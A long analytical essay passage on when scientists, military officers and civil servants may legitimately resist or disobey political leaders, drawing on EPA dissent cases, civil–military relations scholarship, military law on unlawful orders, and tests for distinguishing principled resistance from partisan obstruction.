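Scientists usually have no licence to lose. Their duties come from the methods of their field, the judgment of other scientists and the integrity policies that federal agencies have adopted, mostly since 2009. An agency can rewrite its policy, so scientists have less outside support than lawyers do. How much resistance their duties justify depends on what they are resisting.

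Refusing to falsify a finding is the easiest case to defend. An election gives the winner the right to choose policy, but it cannot change what a measurement showed. A false finding also deceives Congress, the courts and the voters, who need accurate information to hold the leader to account. In September 2019 President Trump said Hurricane Dorian threatened Alabama, and local forecasters told the public it did not. Their parent agency then issued an unsigned statement disavowing their correction. An outside panel found that the agency's acting head, Neil Jacobs, had violated its integrity policy, but he kept his post.

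Publishing against instructions is harder to justify. An agency may have good reasons to hold back a draft, and scientists who work for it do not own its reports. In 2017 someone leaked a draft health department study that found refugees paid more in taxes than they cost. National Review argues that the study had serious flaws and that the administration was right to reject it. Even so, the leak did not stop the president from limiting refugee numbers, and it let the public judge one of his reasons for doing so. That makes it less of a usurpation than quietly stalling the limit would have been. Scientists have a better case for speaking when the work is finished and they speak openly. In 2006 James Hansen, a NASA climate scientist, told the *New York Times* that officials were trying to vet his lectures and interviews, and NASA changed its policy to let scientists discuss their work with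 the press.

A scientist who opposes a policy choice has the weakest professional grounds for resisting it, because scientists can know how much harm a pollutant does without knowing how much a country should pay to prevent it.

### The EPA declaration of dissent

On 30 June 2025 about 270 current and former EPA staff signed a "Declaration of Dissent", according to a letter to the agency's head, Lee Zeldin, published by Senator Van Hollen's office (2026). They accused the agency's leaders of ignoring scientific consensus to benefit polluters, closing its research office, abandoning vulnerable communities and creating a culture of fear. Only the first complaint is mainly scientific, and it is also partly about policy.

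The signers had not refused any work, so the declaration was criticism rather than resistance. The EPA nevertheless put close to 150 of them on leave and investigated them (Bogardus, *Senate Democrats demand EPA rehire dissent letter signers*, 2026). It later fired around 15, purportedly because they had "public-facing" roles (Government Executive, *EPA workers fired over dissent letter appeal to MSPB*, 2025), and suspended many others. The agency said it would not tolerate career staff who undermined the administration's agenda.

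PEER's *Blockbuster New Documents Show EPA Employees Should Never Have Been Fired* (2026) describes an internal email in which an EPA employment lawyer advised that the letter was probably protected speech. Agency leaders disregarded the advice a day later. PEER represents some of the signers, but the email is still awkward for the agency, as is the treatment of similar letters elsewhere. PEER reports that signers at NASA and the National Science Foundation faced no discipline, and that FEMA reinstated its signers after eight months of paid leave.

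According to *Fired EPA dissenters sue for reinstatement, alleging First Amendment violations* (Wagner, 2026), six of the fired employees appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board in December 2025, and seven more sued in mid-2026, arguing that the EPA had picked them because they had fewer job protections. The central question still appears undecided. Since the signers wrote as private citizens, courts will probably weigh their interest in speaking against any disruption to the agency's work. *Deep State strikes, as EPA employees who signed anti-Trump letter sue* (Lucas, 2026) includes the reply that it is "arrogant" to assume a right to federal employment. But the signers need only the much narrower right not to be punished for lawful speech.

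EPA scientists' training makes them worth hearing on whether the agency has misread the evidence. It adds little to their right to criticise the closure of an office, which an EPA accountant has too.

### "Gold standard science" and the limits of expertise

In May 2025 President Trump issued an order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, requiring agencies to use science that is reproducible, transparent about uncertainty and open to unbiased peer review. It prohibits falsification, so a scientist who refuses to falsify a finding can cite the president's own order. Few scientists object to these standards. Critics object mainly to the enforcement, because a senior political appointee in each agency handles alleged violations and may be a colleague of the person who wanted the finding changed.

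One of the order's examples is a fair criticism of experts for building a preference for caution into what looked like a finding. Federal fisheries staff had estimated the danger of lobster fishing to rare whales using pessimistic assumptions, some of which they thought were very likely wrong. In 2023 an appeals court ruled that the law required a best estimate and did not let the agency give the whales the benefit of the doubt.

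Scientists can't remove such preferences completely. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that deciding whether evidence is strong enough depends partly on how bad it would be to be wrong. This applies to leaders too, since an appointee who demands near-certainty before accepting that a chemical is dangerous has made a policy choice that favours its makers. At best, both can state the uncertainty and their assumptions, so that whoever has authority can choose how much risk to accept.

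The Supreme Court made a similar distinction in 2019, when it reviewed a plan to add a citizenship question to the census. Census Bureau experts had warned that the question would reduce response rates and produce worse data than existing records. National Review complains that a lower court's reliance on such experts gave them a veto over the president. But the Supreme Court held that the commerce secretary could reasonably weigh their evidence and still add the question. It blocked the plan because his stated reason was contrived.

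On this approach, an analyst at the benefits agency may refuse to change a forecast that Order A will cost more in emergency care than it saves. If the leader reads the forecast and orders the cut anyway, the analyst's expertise provides no further reason to resist.

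## Military officers and civilian leaders

Military officers, like lawyers and scientists, belong to a profession with its own standards. Lawyers and scientists can resist by withholding a signature or a finding, but officers command people with weapons. In September 1973, Chile's commanders overthrew President Salvador Allende, claiming that he had broken the constitution. The lower house of congress had made the same complaint a few weeks earlier. After the coup, the commanders ruled for more than sixteen years.

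Obedient soldiers can be just as dangerous. In June 1989 Chinese troops followed orders to clear protesters from Beijing and killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands. Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Army, had refused to lead his men into the city, but they went in without him and he was sent to prison.

### Objective control and the right to be wrong

Samuel Huntington, a political scientist at Harvard, gave the classic answer to the first danger in *The Soldier and the State* (1957). Under "objective control", civilians let officers run military matters, and officers stay out of politics in return. The alternative, "subjective control", keeps the army loyal by tying it to one party or class, which makes it a political weapon. In his account, an officer who receives a legal order from an authorised superior "does not hesitate, he does not substitute his own views; he obeys instantly".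 He thought officers should put obedience before conscience in all but the most extreme cases.

Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, doubted that professionalism alone explains obedience. In *Armed Servants* (2003) he treats civilians as principals and officers as their agents. Civilians decide how closely to watch, and officers decide whether to "work", meaning to do what civilians want, or to "shirk". Shirking has little to do with laziness. It includes dragging out a task, leaking, and inflating the estimate of troops an unwelcome mission would need. In simplified form, an officer shirks when:

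gain from doing it the officer's way > chance of getting caught × cost of the punishment

The formula fits the civil service equally well, and helps to explain why quiet delay is more tempting than refusal.

Feaver also argues that civilians have "a right to be wrong". Officers may know far more about the risks of a war, but how much risk a country should accept is a political question, and voters chose the civilians to answer it. Similarly, an analyst can forecast a pollutant's harm without being entitled to decide how much of it the public should accept. In 2022 eight former defence secretaries and five former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs of Staff endorsed civilians' right to be wrong in an open letter.

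### Milburn's case for disobeying lawful orders

In *Breaking Ranks* (2010), Andrew Milburn, then a lieutenant colonel in the Marines, argued that an officer must sometimes disobey a lawful order. Enlisted troops swear to obey the officers above them, whereas officers swear only to support and defend the Constitution. Milburn inferred that officers keep their moral autonomy. He added that strategy and policy now overlap too much for officers to leave policy to civilians, and that Congress and the courts may act too late to prevent a disaster. His main example was the decision in May 2003 to disband Iraq's army and other security institutions, which put thousands of armed and angry men out of work. He asked why commanders should not have refused, if any reasonable person could have foreseen the result.

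The weak point in Milburn's argument is his definition of an immoral order as one likely to harm the nation, the military or subordinates in a way that its benefits don't clearly outweigh. This definition covers orders that are merely unwise, so an official who adopted it could refuse Order A. General Douglas MacArthur was sure in 1951 that President Truman's refusal to widen the Korean War would harm the nation, and Truman dismissed him for challenging that policy in public.

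Milburn had cited another officer, Paul Yingling, on Congress's neglect of its war powers. But Yingling (2010), in *Breaking Ranks?*, objects that under Milburn's view, officers could replace the public's will, as expressed in law, with their own judgment and would answer only to their consciences.

In *What Discord Follows*, a later reply to Milburn, Cohn, Margulies and Robinson (2019) separate three kinds of disobedience that Milburn does not distinguish. They see little problem with an officer who departs from an instruction to achieve its purpose. General Mark Milley, as head of the army, gave the example of an officer told to seize Hill 101 who finds the enemy on Hill 102. They also accept that conscience must prevail over some lawful orders, though they think it hard to say which. They object to disobedience based on an officer's belief that the policy itself is wrong. The officer in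 Milley's example knows what the commander wanted, but an officer who overrules a president on strategy has to decide what the country wants, which elections exist to settle.

Milburn is more convincing on how to disobey. A third of the officers he surveyed favoured indirect methods such as leaking and "slow-rolling", or deliberately delaying an order. He rejects these methods because officers can be wrong, and one who stalls an order in secret never has to answer for the mistake. He asks readers to imagine a service chief stalling an order to let gay people serve openly, much as army leaders had stalled racial integration. General James Amos, the head of the Marine Corps, publicly opposed open service but carried out the change after Congress voted for it in December 2010.

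### The rule on unlawful orders

American military law gives service members a narrower right to refuse than Milburn wanted. It treats orders in three ways:

| Order | Duty | If the service member refuses | If the service member obeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful | Obey | Court-martial | No offence |
| Doubtful | Courts presume it lawful | Guilty if a judge later finds it lawful | Normally has a defence, even if it was unlawful |
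| Manifestly unlawful | Refuse | No offence | No defence |

The military's highest court has described manifestly unlawful orders as orders to commit a crime that are so plainly beyond a commander's power "as to admit of no rational doubt of their unlawfulness". The defence of obeying orders fails if the accused knew the order was unlawful, or if "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. A service member may also refuse an order that is unlawful but not manifestly so, but risks a military judge later ruling that the order was lawful.

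Ghiotto, in *(Un)lawful Orders*, cites Kisala, a service member who refused an anthrax vaccine. A court-martial sentenced Kisala to thirty days' confinement and a bad-conduct discharge. In 2004 a federal judge halted the compulsory vaccination programme because regulators had not properly approved the vaccine for that use, but the military's highest court upheld Kisala's conviction two years later.

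Most difficult orders fall into the doubtful group because a government rarely orders a crime without offering a legal justification, and an officer can seldom be certain that the justification is wrong. From September 2025, American forces killed people on boats that the administration said were carrying drugs. Government lawyers approved the strikes on the theory that the country was at war with drug cartels, while many outside experts called them unlawful killings. The Pentagon's manual on the law of war gives firing on the shipwrecked as an example of a clearly illegal order, but officials defended even a second strike on 2 September that killed two survivors clinging to the wreckage after the first. They said the wreck was still a lawful target.

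The doubtful group resembles Order C, but the law puts more pressure to obey on soldiers than on civilians. A soldier who guesses wrong may go to prison, while a civilian may lose a job, and a federal statute protects many civilians who guess right. Maurer (2025) proposes that Congress create a safe harbour for officers caught in such conflicts, both to check the president and to tell officers how to proceed. That would reduce the pressure to obey, although Congress would still have to decide how sure an officer must be before refusing.

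### General Milley in 2020 and 2021

Milley became chairman of the Joint Chiefs in October 2019. The chairman is the country's most senior officer, but Congress made the post advisory. Operational orders go from the president and the defence secretary to regional commanders. Ghiotto notes that the chairman cannot order anyone to carry them out.

During the protests of June 2020, President Trump wanted to send active-duty troops into American cities. Mark Esper, the defence secretary, recalled that Trump asked General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether soldiers could shoot protesters in the legs. Milley argued against using the troops, and Trump did not give the order. Milley also apologised in public for walking in combat uniform with Trump to a photo opportunity near the White House. None of this was resistance, since advising against an order before a leader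 gives it is part of the chairman's job.

Milley's later conduct is harder to judge. Bob Woodward and Robert Costa reported in *Peril* (2021) that he phoned his Chinese counterpart twice, in October 2020 and January 2021, to tell him that the United States was not about to attack. They also reported that on 8 January, two days after the attack on the Capitol, Milley told the officers who handle nuclear launch orders to involve him before acting on one. Milley told senators that the defence secretaries' staffs knew of the calls and that he was conveying what he believed the president intended. He said he had only reviewed the existing launch procedure, under which the chairman is consulted but does not give the order.

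Alexander Vindman, an army officer who testified against Trump in the first impeachment, said that if the reports were true, Milley had usurped civilian authority and should resign. Scholars of civil–military relations were more inclined to consider the circumstances. Kori Schake, whom Ghiotto quotes, wrote that the failure of other checks had left military leaders with "a disproportionate responsibility". John Dehn, a law professor who has written at length about Milley, wants senior officers to test questionable orders for "constitutional fidelity".

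By Milley's account, he did nothing improper on 8 January. If he meant that a launch needed his agreement, he claimed a veto that Congress had denied to the chairman, and fear of an unstable president did not give him that authority. He might have prevented a catastrophe, but the next chairman to claim a veto might have worse reasons. In 2019, Cohn and colleagues had warned that praising officers as the "adults in the room" encourages the public to rely on generals to restrain elected leaders.

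### Six members of Congress and a video

In November 2025 six Democratic members of Congress who had served in the military or the intelligence services posted a video addressed to serving personnel. Senator Mark Kelly, a retired navy captain, said, "Our laws are clear. You can refuse illegal orders" (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Judge Leans to Mark Kelly Free-Speech Claim in Hegseth Fight*). Another speaker said that personnel *must* refuse illegal orders, though strictly they must refuse only manifestly unlawful ones. President Trump called the video seditious behaviour, punishable by death.

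Of the six, only Kelly remained subject to military discipline, because the armed forces can recall a retired officer to duty, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can DOD Limit Retirees' Speech?*. The proceedings then went as follows:

- On 5 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, censured Kelly for conduct unbecoming an officer and for harming good order and discipline, and began a review that could cut his rank and pension. Kelly sued a week later.
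- In February a grand jury refused to charge the lawmakers. On 12 February Judge Richard Leon temporarily blocked the Pentagon from punishing Kelly, ruling that it had violated his freedom of speech, as PBS's *Judge temporarily blocks Pentagon from punishing Sen. Kelly for call to resist* (2026) reported. The government appealed.
- On 7 May an appeals court heard the case, and two of its three judges seemed to favour Kelly. One of them, Judge Cornelia Pillard, noted that the naval academy teaches the duty to refuse illegal orders, according to Reason (2026).
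- On 10 November the House of Representatives voted to shelve a resolution to impeach Hegseth. The resolution, from the Republican Thomas Massie, included an allegation of retaliation against Kelly, as reported by Murray (2026), in *Hegseth ouster stalls, but Kelly feud goes on*.

The appeals court does not appear to have ruled yet. The government's lawyer argued that a retired officer who doesn't want the obligations of military membership must give up its benefits. Bloomberg Government's *Court Leans to Mark Kelly Over Pentagon in Free-Speech Fight* reports that the lawyer also cited Kelly's later criticism of military operations as evidence that the senator was really urging troops to disobey *lawful* orders. But neither the video nor the censure letter identified any order that troops should refuse.

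This helps Kelly in court but made the video less useful to the troops. Someone ordered to fire on a suspected smuggler's boat already knew that troops can refuse illegal orders, but needed to know whether this order was illegal. The video did not address that question, and it also left out the presumption that the order was lawful.

### An order to kill a rival

In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court held that former presidents have absolute immunity from prosecution for acts within their exclusive constitutional powers, and at least presumptive immunity for other official acts. Justice Sotomayor wrote in dissent that a president who ordered the Navy's SEAL Team 6 to assassinate a political rival would be immune under the ruling.

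The ruling protects the president but does not make the order lawful. An order to murder a rival with no stated justification is manifestly unlawful, so every officer who received it would have to refuse. The president could promise to pardon the killers, but only for federal crimes.

Ghiotto, who spent twelve years as an active-duty military lawyer, thinks the check is weaker than it looks. He imagines a president who has lost an election, refused to leave and blamed the rival for an armed uprising. The president invokes the Insurrection Act, which permits the use of troops at home, and gets a supporting opinion from the Justice Department. The order then passes through at least three people, including the general in charge of North America and the special operations commander below him. Any of them could refuse, but they would have to contradict the government's lawyers, perhaps within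 hours. Their military lawyers may lack the facts, and have careers to protect.

Ghiotto is right that legal advice can cast doubt on whether a criminal order is illegal, though the assassination is an extreme case. Nobody needs legal training to see that killing an unarmed politician is murder. An order to arrest the rival, or to clear protesters from around a courthouse, would be much easier to disguise as lawful.

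On 3 December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. According to prosecutors, he told them to break in and to open fire if necessary. Many soldiers held back, and some bowed in apology to the people blocking their way. Parsons (2025) argues in *Obedience to Civilian Authority Is Dangerous Too* that the troops had a duty to refuse, even though the orders were not patently illegal to an ordinary soldier that night, since a president may declare martial law. Parsons reasons that an army that attacks the opposition for the president has taken a side, so political neutrality can require disobedience.

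Parsons may overstate how lawful the orders looked. South Korea's constitution lets the assembly end martial law by a vote, so using force to stop the vote was hard to mistake for a legal act. His principle is still valuable when the law is unclear. He limits it to passive refusal by people who accept their punishment, which rules out a coup. Schake and another critic, Jason Smith, stress the risk of misuse, and Parsons admits he has not defined precisely which orders the principle covers.

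### What service members say they would do

The rule works only if troops can recognise an unlawful order and are willing to refuse it. Charli Carpenter and Geraldine Santoso, of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, surveyed 818 active-duty troops in June 2025. Only 9 percent said they would obey any order, and about four in five recognised a duty to disobey illegal ones. When asked for examples, 26 percent named harming civilians, the most common answer. These results are encouraging about manifest crimes, but they are weak evidence of what troops would do with a doubtful order that came with a legal opinion.

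An army mental health team surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq in 2006. Only 55 percent of the soldiers and 40 percent of the Marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian, and more than a quarter of each group had faced ethical situations in which they did not know what to do. These troops were in combat and were asked about comrades rather than orders, so the results are not comparable with those from 2025. But they suggest that loyalty to a unit can outweigh a rule that everyone knows.

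Milburn's survey covered 20 senior officers at the Marine Corps War College, two of them apparently from foreign forces. All 20 said they would disobey a lawful order in some circumstances, such as when it would get people killed needlessly. The sample is far too small to represent the officer corps. Cohn and colleagues mention other research that found both civilians and service members now consider military disobedience more acceptable than they once did. All these surveys record what people say, and Milgram's experiments showed that people predict obedience badly.

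### Which military norms suit civilians

The military's objection to slow-rolling applies in full to civilian officials. Elected leaders' right to be wrong also applies, since it depends on who may decide, not on who has weapons. Parsons's restriction to passive refusal applies to civilian officials as well.

Civilian officials have much less reason than soldiers to obey instantly. Armies train soldiers to do so because a unit under fire has no time to debate, but a benefits agency can nearly always take a day to ask its lawyers. A civilian who receives Order C should therefore press for a legal answer first, rather than presume the order is lawful as a soldier must. Britain's rule that officials carry out an order that is arguably lawful but refuse one that is clearly unlawful is close to the military rule, but it assumes that lawyers have already given their advice.

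Resignation also differs for soldiers and civilians. Enlisted troops cannot simply leave, and American generals have no tradition of resigning in protest. Some traditionalists oppose even threatening to resign, because the threat gives the military leverage over elected leaders. A civilian who resigns over Order B commands no troops, and so puts much less pressure on the leader.

The duty not to be used for partisan ends also matters in civilian agencies that can coerce people. A leader can use tax inspectors and prosecutors to ruin an opponent. Congress has written part of this duty into law for the Internal Revenue Service. Presidents and their staff may not ask the agency to audit a particular taxpayer, and an employee who receives such a request must report it to an inspector general.

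## Telling principled resistance from partisan obstruction

Suppose two officials at a benefits agency each take three weeks to carry out an order that should take three days. One thinks the order is illegal, and the other wants the new leader to fail. Their delays look the same from outside, and either official may be mistaken about their own motives.

Motive is also an unreliable guide to legitimacy. An official who stalls Order A, the lawful but unwise cut, out of real concern for the recipients still overrides a decision that belonged to the leader. Refusing Order D, which a statute or court forbids, upholds the law even if the official's only motive is dislike of the leader. Scholars have therefore proposed tests that mostly concern what officials do, which others can check.

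### Nou's conditions for disobedience

Most of these tests come from the theory of civil disobedience, in which citizens openly break a law as a protest. Nou (2019), in *Civil Servant Disobedience*, adapts the theory to career staff who openly and sincerely defy political appointees. Nou's earlier catalogue of tactics included slowdowns, but this article leaves them out. Michael Herz, reviewing it for the law journal Jotwell, explains that Nou considers such defiance very hard to justify and sets five conditions:

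- Communication up the hierarchy has broken down. Appointees don't have to take their staff's advice, but they do have to give it attention.
- The official has already tried every internal channel that has some chance of working, such as superiors, the inspector general or the Merit Systems Protection Board.
- The official acts only on matters within their expertise and keeps to the norms of their profession.
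- The official is willing to accept the legal consequences.
- The leaders have clearly violated a value such as legality, scientific integrity or morality. Nou concentrates on clearly illegal orders but allows that a lawful one might be repugnant enough.

Herz objects that the last condition covers how clear the violation is but not how serious. An order that skips a minor signature is clearly irregular but hardly worth defying. Herz also asks whether officials ever have a *duty* to disobey, which Nou does not discuss. Under the English ruling on the Rwanda scheme, officials must refuse a plan that is clearly contrary to domestic law.

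The comparison with civil disobedience is limited because a protester acts as a private citizen, while an official who blocks scheduled payments uses powers that the public granted for another purpose and may affect thousands of people. This is a reason to be stricter with officials than with protesters, at least when the order is lawful.

### A legal source and authorised channels

The simplest test is whether the official can point to a statute, a judgment or a professional rule that somebody else wrote. This excludes anyone whose only complaint is that the policy is foolish. An official who refuses an unlawful order is disobeying a superior but not the law. Charles Black, a constitutional lawyer, argued similarly in 1965 that civil rights protesters who broke segregation laws were often just claiming a right under the federal Constitution.

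The test can be too generous, because an official can usually find a convenient reading of a vague statute. One safeguard is to ask whether a lawyer who liked the policy would read the law the same way. The test can also be too strict, because it doesn't help someone facing Order B, the lawful but gravely unjust cut.

Requiring officials to try authorised channels before they resist identifies those who skip the argument because they expect to lose it. Officials could take their objections to the agency's lawyers, an inspector general or, as Hemmer proposes, a court. However, leaders control many of these channels, which weakens the test. In the Blog of the APA's *Accounting for Institutional Limitations on Agency under Trump* (2025), the sociologist Jaime Kucinskas describes a senior EPA official who questioned an unusual request from the agency's head. Colleagues told her that the administrator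 had decided and that it was not her decision, although it was supposed to be part of her job. Her superiors later gave some of her authority to someone more willing to sign.

Officials probably meet Nou's first condition if their leaders punish people for asking questions, though losing one argument is not enough. Leaders who close the channels for dissent therefore make disobedience easier to justify.

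### Openness and the problem of secrecy

Open refusal leaves the leader free to respond, but it makes officials easy to punish. The EPA staff who signed the 2025 declaration of dissent had only criticised their leaders, but the agency still put many of the signers on leave. If an agency punishes criticism, colleagues with more serious objections will learn to hide them.

Joel Mintz, a law professor and former EPA lawyer, responded to Nou in *Civil Servant Resistance at the EPA* (2020). The agency's history under President Reagan is a hard case for the openness test, because open objections alone might well have failed. EDGI, a network of researchers who monitor environmental policy, reports in *EPA Under Siege* (2023) that the number of civil cases regional offices referred to headquarters fell by 79 percent in two years. It attributes the end of this period partly to leaks, press reports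 and congressional investigations, which exposed conflicts of interest, lying under oath and obstruction of justice. A former official recalls in Democracy Journal that career staff also worked behind the scenes from 1980 to 1982 to build support for the agency in Congress.

Secrecy can serve different purposes, however. Officials who secretly delay a policy take the decision away from Congress and the president, while those who leak information leave it with them. It therefore helps to ask why openness would defeat the resistance. If the leader would lawfully overrule the official, secrecy only preserves the official's private veto. But secrecy may be the only way to get the facts to someone with authority to act if the leader would destroy the evidence or illegally punish the witness.

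Some philosophers of civil disobedience similarly accept a covert act if the person later admits it and explains the reasons, as *Uncivil Obedience* (Bulman-Pozen and Pozen, 2015) notes. Mark Felt, the FBI official who helped expose Watergate, would not easily meet this condition, because he did not identify himself until 2005. Nixon had also passed him over for the bureau's top job, so his motives may have been mixed. But his information was substantially true, and it helped others hold the president to account.

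In the worst cases, officials cannot reasonably be expected to disclose their resistance even afterward. If Georg Duckwitz had announced in 1943 that he was warning Denmark's Jews, he would have defeated the purpose of the warning. The openness test assumes that somebody with legitimate authority can correct the leader or the official, which was not true under Nazi occupation. But officials may decide too readily that their own democracy has reached that point, so they should base that judgment on evidence everyone can see, such as a leader defying final court rulings or canceling an election.

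### Consequences, proportion and reversibility

Martin Luther King Jr. wrote that a person who breaks an unjust law must do so openly and "with a willingness to accept the penalty". This test discourages people who want to block a policy without risking anything themselves. It can't show that someone who resists is right, since a fanatic may accept punishment gladly. The philosopher Marshall Cohen called it "mindless" to suppose that a willingness to pay the penalty could justify murder or arson.

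The test also favours officials who can afford to lose their jobs. Some of the civil servants Kucinskas interviewed felt unable to leave because they had student loans or were close to retirement. The test should also cover only lawful penalties, because an official who refuses Order D has no duty to accept dismissal for obeying a statute.

Herz suggests judging how far resistance may go by the proportionality test that European courts apply to governments. Roughly, a measure passes if it serves a legitimate aim, nothing milder would work, and its harm is not out of proportion to its benefit. An official usually has a milder option. For example, declining to sign a letter damages the leader's authority less than persuading the whole office to stop work.

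Proportion does not depend on whether an act is lawful or peaceful. Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, observed that a strike by ambulance drivers may do more harm than many acts of violence. A benefits office that stops processing claims to protest Order B could hurt the people it wants to help.

The case for openly pausing an order depends partly on whether the effects of delay and of compliance can be reversed. If a leader orders staff to delete the agency's only payment records, a day's delay does almost no harm, while the deletion may be impossible to undo. The case for a pause is then strong even if the law is uncertain. It is much weaker if the order changes a form that the agency could change back next week.

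### Resistance by following the rules

In April 1993 a group of California motorists protested against the 55-mile-an-hour speed limit by driving at exactly 55. They infuriated other drivers, and the police could do little because nobody had broken the law. Bulman-Pozen and Pozen call this "uncivil obedience". They define it as a sincere, legal act that criticizes a law or policy, aims to change or disrupt it, and provokes people by following the rules in an unexpected way.

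Workers do something similar when they "work to rule". In 2012, after contract talks failed, American Airlines pilots began reporting every small fault, including ones they would previously have fixed by switching a system off and on. Staff at the benefits agency could slow Order A in the same way by checking every recipient's file against every line of the manual before stopping a payment.

The earlier tests can miss this tactic because the staff can cite a written rule, use only authorised procedures and face no legal penalty. Yet the cut may never take effect. Bulman-Pozen and Pozen argue that uncivil obedience threatens the values of public law as much as civil disobedience does, and that public law has weaker defences against it than private law does.

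Many officials who over-comply would not qualify as uncivilly obedient, because they don't want anyone to notice that they are protesting. But strict compliance isn't always obstruction, since some rules, such as a recipient's right to a hearing, exist to slow the government down. A reasonable test is whether the official would apply the rule just as strictly to an order they liked.

### Symmetry between parties

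The most direct test for partisanship is whether the official would do the same to a leader of the other party. The comparison has to keep everything else the same, including the law, the likely harm and the quality of the legal advice. An official who calls a cut "gravely unjust" under one president and the same cut "regrettable" under another fails the test.

Symmetry is hard to observe because opposing parties rarely issue identical orders. Colleagues can look at the official's record, or ask the official to state the objection without mentioning the leader. Kucinskas found a small example of apparent symmetry. Some staff under Trump avoided the phrase "climate change" and described their projects as environmental mitigation. Others said they relabelled their work whenever the administration changed.

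An official can pass this test and still be wrong to resist. Someone who blocks every president's attempt to shrink the agency is even-handed but puts the agency ahead of the voters. Resistance can also fall mostly on one party without being partisan, because one leader may issue more unlawful orders than another. Counts of resistance under each president therefore prove little without a comparison of the orders.

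### What interviews and surveys show about motives

Kucinskas began in 2017 by looking for people who were likely to resist. Research teams collected 391 surveys at the science and climate marches in Washington, but only 12 respondents were federal civil servants willing to give an interview, and only seven did. Kucinskas and a co-author, Yvonne Zylan, found the rest mostly through professional networks. They interviewed 77 people in three waves between 2017 and 2020, according to the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Deal with Political Chaos Above*. Everyone asked about their politics identified as a centrist or a Democrat.

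A paper drawing on 127 interviews concludes that most civil servants "largely sought to comply at work" despite widespread dissatisfaction, according to Hamilton College (2024). Few reported slow-walking, because it conflicted with their professional culture. Only about five people resisted overtly. One, a lawyer, told an appointee that a plan was illegal, and refused to sign a document after someone had edited it to say the opposite of what she meant. She felt able to do this because a more senior Republican appointee was protecting her. Even the strongest resisters helped appointees with many other initiatives, which suggests they were not trying to make the administration fail.

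The sample makes the low number more informative, since a search among protesters and Democrats should have turned up more resisters than a random sample would. But an official who was secretly sabotaging the president had good reason to hide it from a sociologist. The open dissenters were also more likely to attend protests and rallies. Kucinskas links this to their values, though a critic could link it to their politics. Comparing the interviews across presidents can't settle whether values or politics explain it, because the 11 former employees included for contrast had worked in places such as Reagan's EPA and the civil rights division under George W. Bush, both under Republican presidents.

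The interviews also show that an official who works slowly may not be resisting. One man in international affairs received contradictory instructions from different appointees, had seen colleagues punished for missteps, and decided that "doing little" was safer. An appointee could easily see this as obstruction.

By contrast, *DEEP STATE*, an article in the conservative outlet The Daily Signal, reports a poll in which 75 percent of one group of federal employees said they would disobey a lawful order from Trump if they thought it was bad policy. The group was limited to Washington-area employees who earned at least $150,000 and had voted for Kamala Harris. If they meant it, they would fail almost every test here. But saying so to a pollster carries no risk, and the figure does not show whether they would also disobey a Democratic president.

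The best quantitative evidence on motives comes from Brazil. *Exit, Voice, and Sabotage* (Schuster, Mikkelsen and colleagues, 2021) surveyed federal officials in 2017 under President Michel Temer, who had taken office after Congress impeached Dilma Rousseff. Of the 26,616 officials invited, about 1,700 answered all the relevant questions. These officials said how often they would react in various ways if managers insisted on a policy that the officials were convinced was against the public interest and could cause significant harm.

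| Reaction | Would do it "often" or "always or almost always" |
|---|---|
| Try to convince management to stop the policy | 64.3% |
| Privately try to convince colleagues not to implement it | 38.3% |
| Quit rather than implement it | 33.7% |
| Privately inform outside groups or the media | 30.4% |
| Privately try to disobey | 25.1% |
| Privately undermine it inside the agency | 24.4% |

The researchers also measured public service motivation, using 16 statements such as "I am prepared to make sacrifices for the good of society". Each extra point of motivation was associated with an increase of 0.7 in willingness to argue, 0.5 in willingness to quit and 0.2 in willingness to sabotage, all on scales from 0 to 4. So the officials most willing to sabotage a harmful policy tended to be somewhat more public-spirited than their colleagues. However, one component of motivation, commitment to public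 values such as equal opportunity and ethical conduct, had no significant link to sabotage.

These are stated intentions, and the people who replied may not be typical. More fundamentally, officials had to assume they were already convinced that the policy was harmful, so their answers show that sincere people are willing to sabotage, but not that they choose the right targets. Schuster and colleagues recognise that a policy may seem "unprincipled" only because officials and politicians have different values. They try to avoid this problem by studying Temer, a president with a 3 percent approval rating who faced serious corruption allegations. That helps, but voters had elected him as vice-president, and the survey question did not mention him.

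Brazilian officials who thought they could easily be dismissed were less willing to sabotage, but no less willing to argue. If that is generally true, weaker job protection could deter sabotage without depriving leaders of honest advice. Kucinskas's interviews suggest otherwise. One manager stopped arguing with an appointee about human rights because everyone who tried had ended up on the appointee's "bad list". The interviews are probably a better guide to what happens when leaders actually retaliate, because the Brazilian officials were answering a hypothetical question in a system with strong job protection.

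### Verdicts on the four test orders

Together, the tests give different answers for the four orders to stop benefit payments.

| Test | A: lawful but unwise | B: lawful but gravely unjust | C: disputed legality | D: clearly forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal source | None | None, only a moral reason | Arguable on both sides | A clear statute or court order |
| Openness | Put the objection on file | Refuse openly or not at all | State the doubt to the leader and lawyers | Refuse openly unless the leader would destroy evidence or retaliate illegally |
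| Authorised channels | Argue before the decision | Argue, then ask for other work | Seek legal advice or a court ruling | Report the order, but do not carry it out meanwhile |
| Consequences | The agency may discipline anyone who stalls | Accept a lawful penalty | Accept a penalty for defying a valid order | No lawful penalty is due |
| Proportion and reversibility | No obstruction is justified | Decline to take part, without stopping others | A short, open pause at most | Keep making the required payments |
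| Symmetry | Treat the same cut alike under either party | Refuse the same cut from either party | Read "good cause" the same way for both | Obey the law under both |
| **Verdict** | **Carry it out or resign** | **Carry it out, resign or openly refuse to take part** | **Press for an answer, then comply unless the order proves clearly unlawful** | **Refuse** |

The verdict on Order B is the most open to challenge. An official may have reasons against causing hunger that nobody could reasonably reject, which is one of Applbaum's conditions, but the leader still has lawful authority to make the cut. An official who personally refuses to carry it out can act on those reasons without denying that authority. The recipients may still go hungry, because someone else can do the work. A coordinated refusal by the whole payments team would protect them better, but it would also give unelected staff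 a veto over a lawful decision.

Reversibility is a reason to pause Order C briefly. Another week of payments costs the government some money, but stopping them may cause a family to miss its rent and lose its home. The official must tell the leader about the pause, and the leader must be able to end it once the lawyers have given an arguable defence of the order. Recipients can then take the dispute to court.

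Under Order D, the official's politics do not matter. A partisan who keeps paying is doing what the law requires.

### An illustration of error costs

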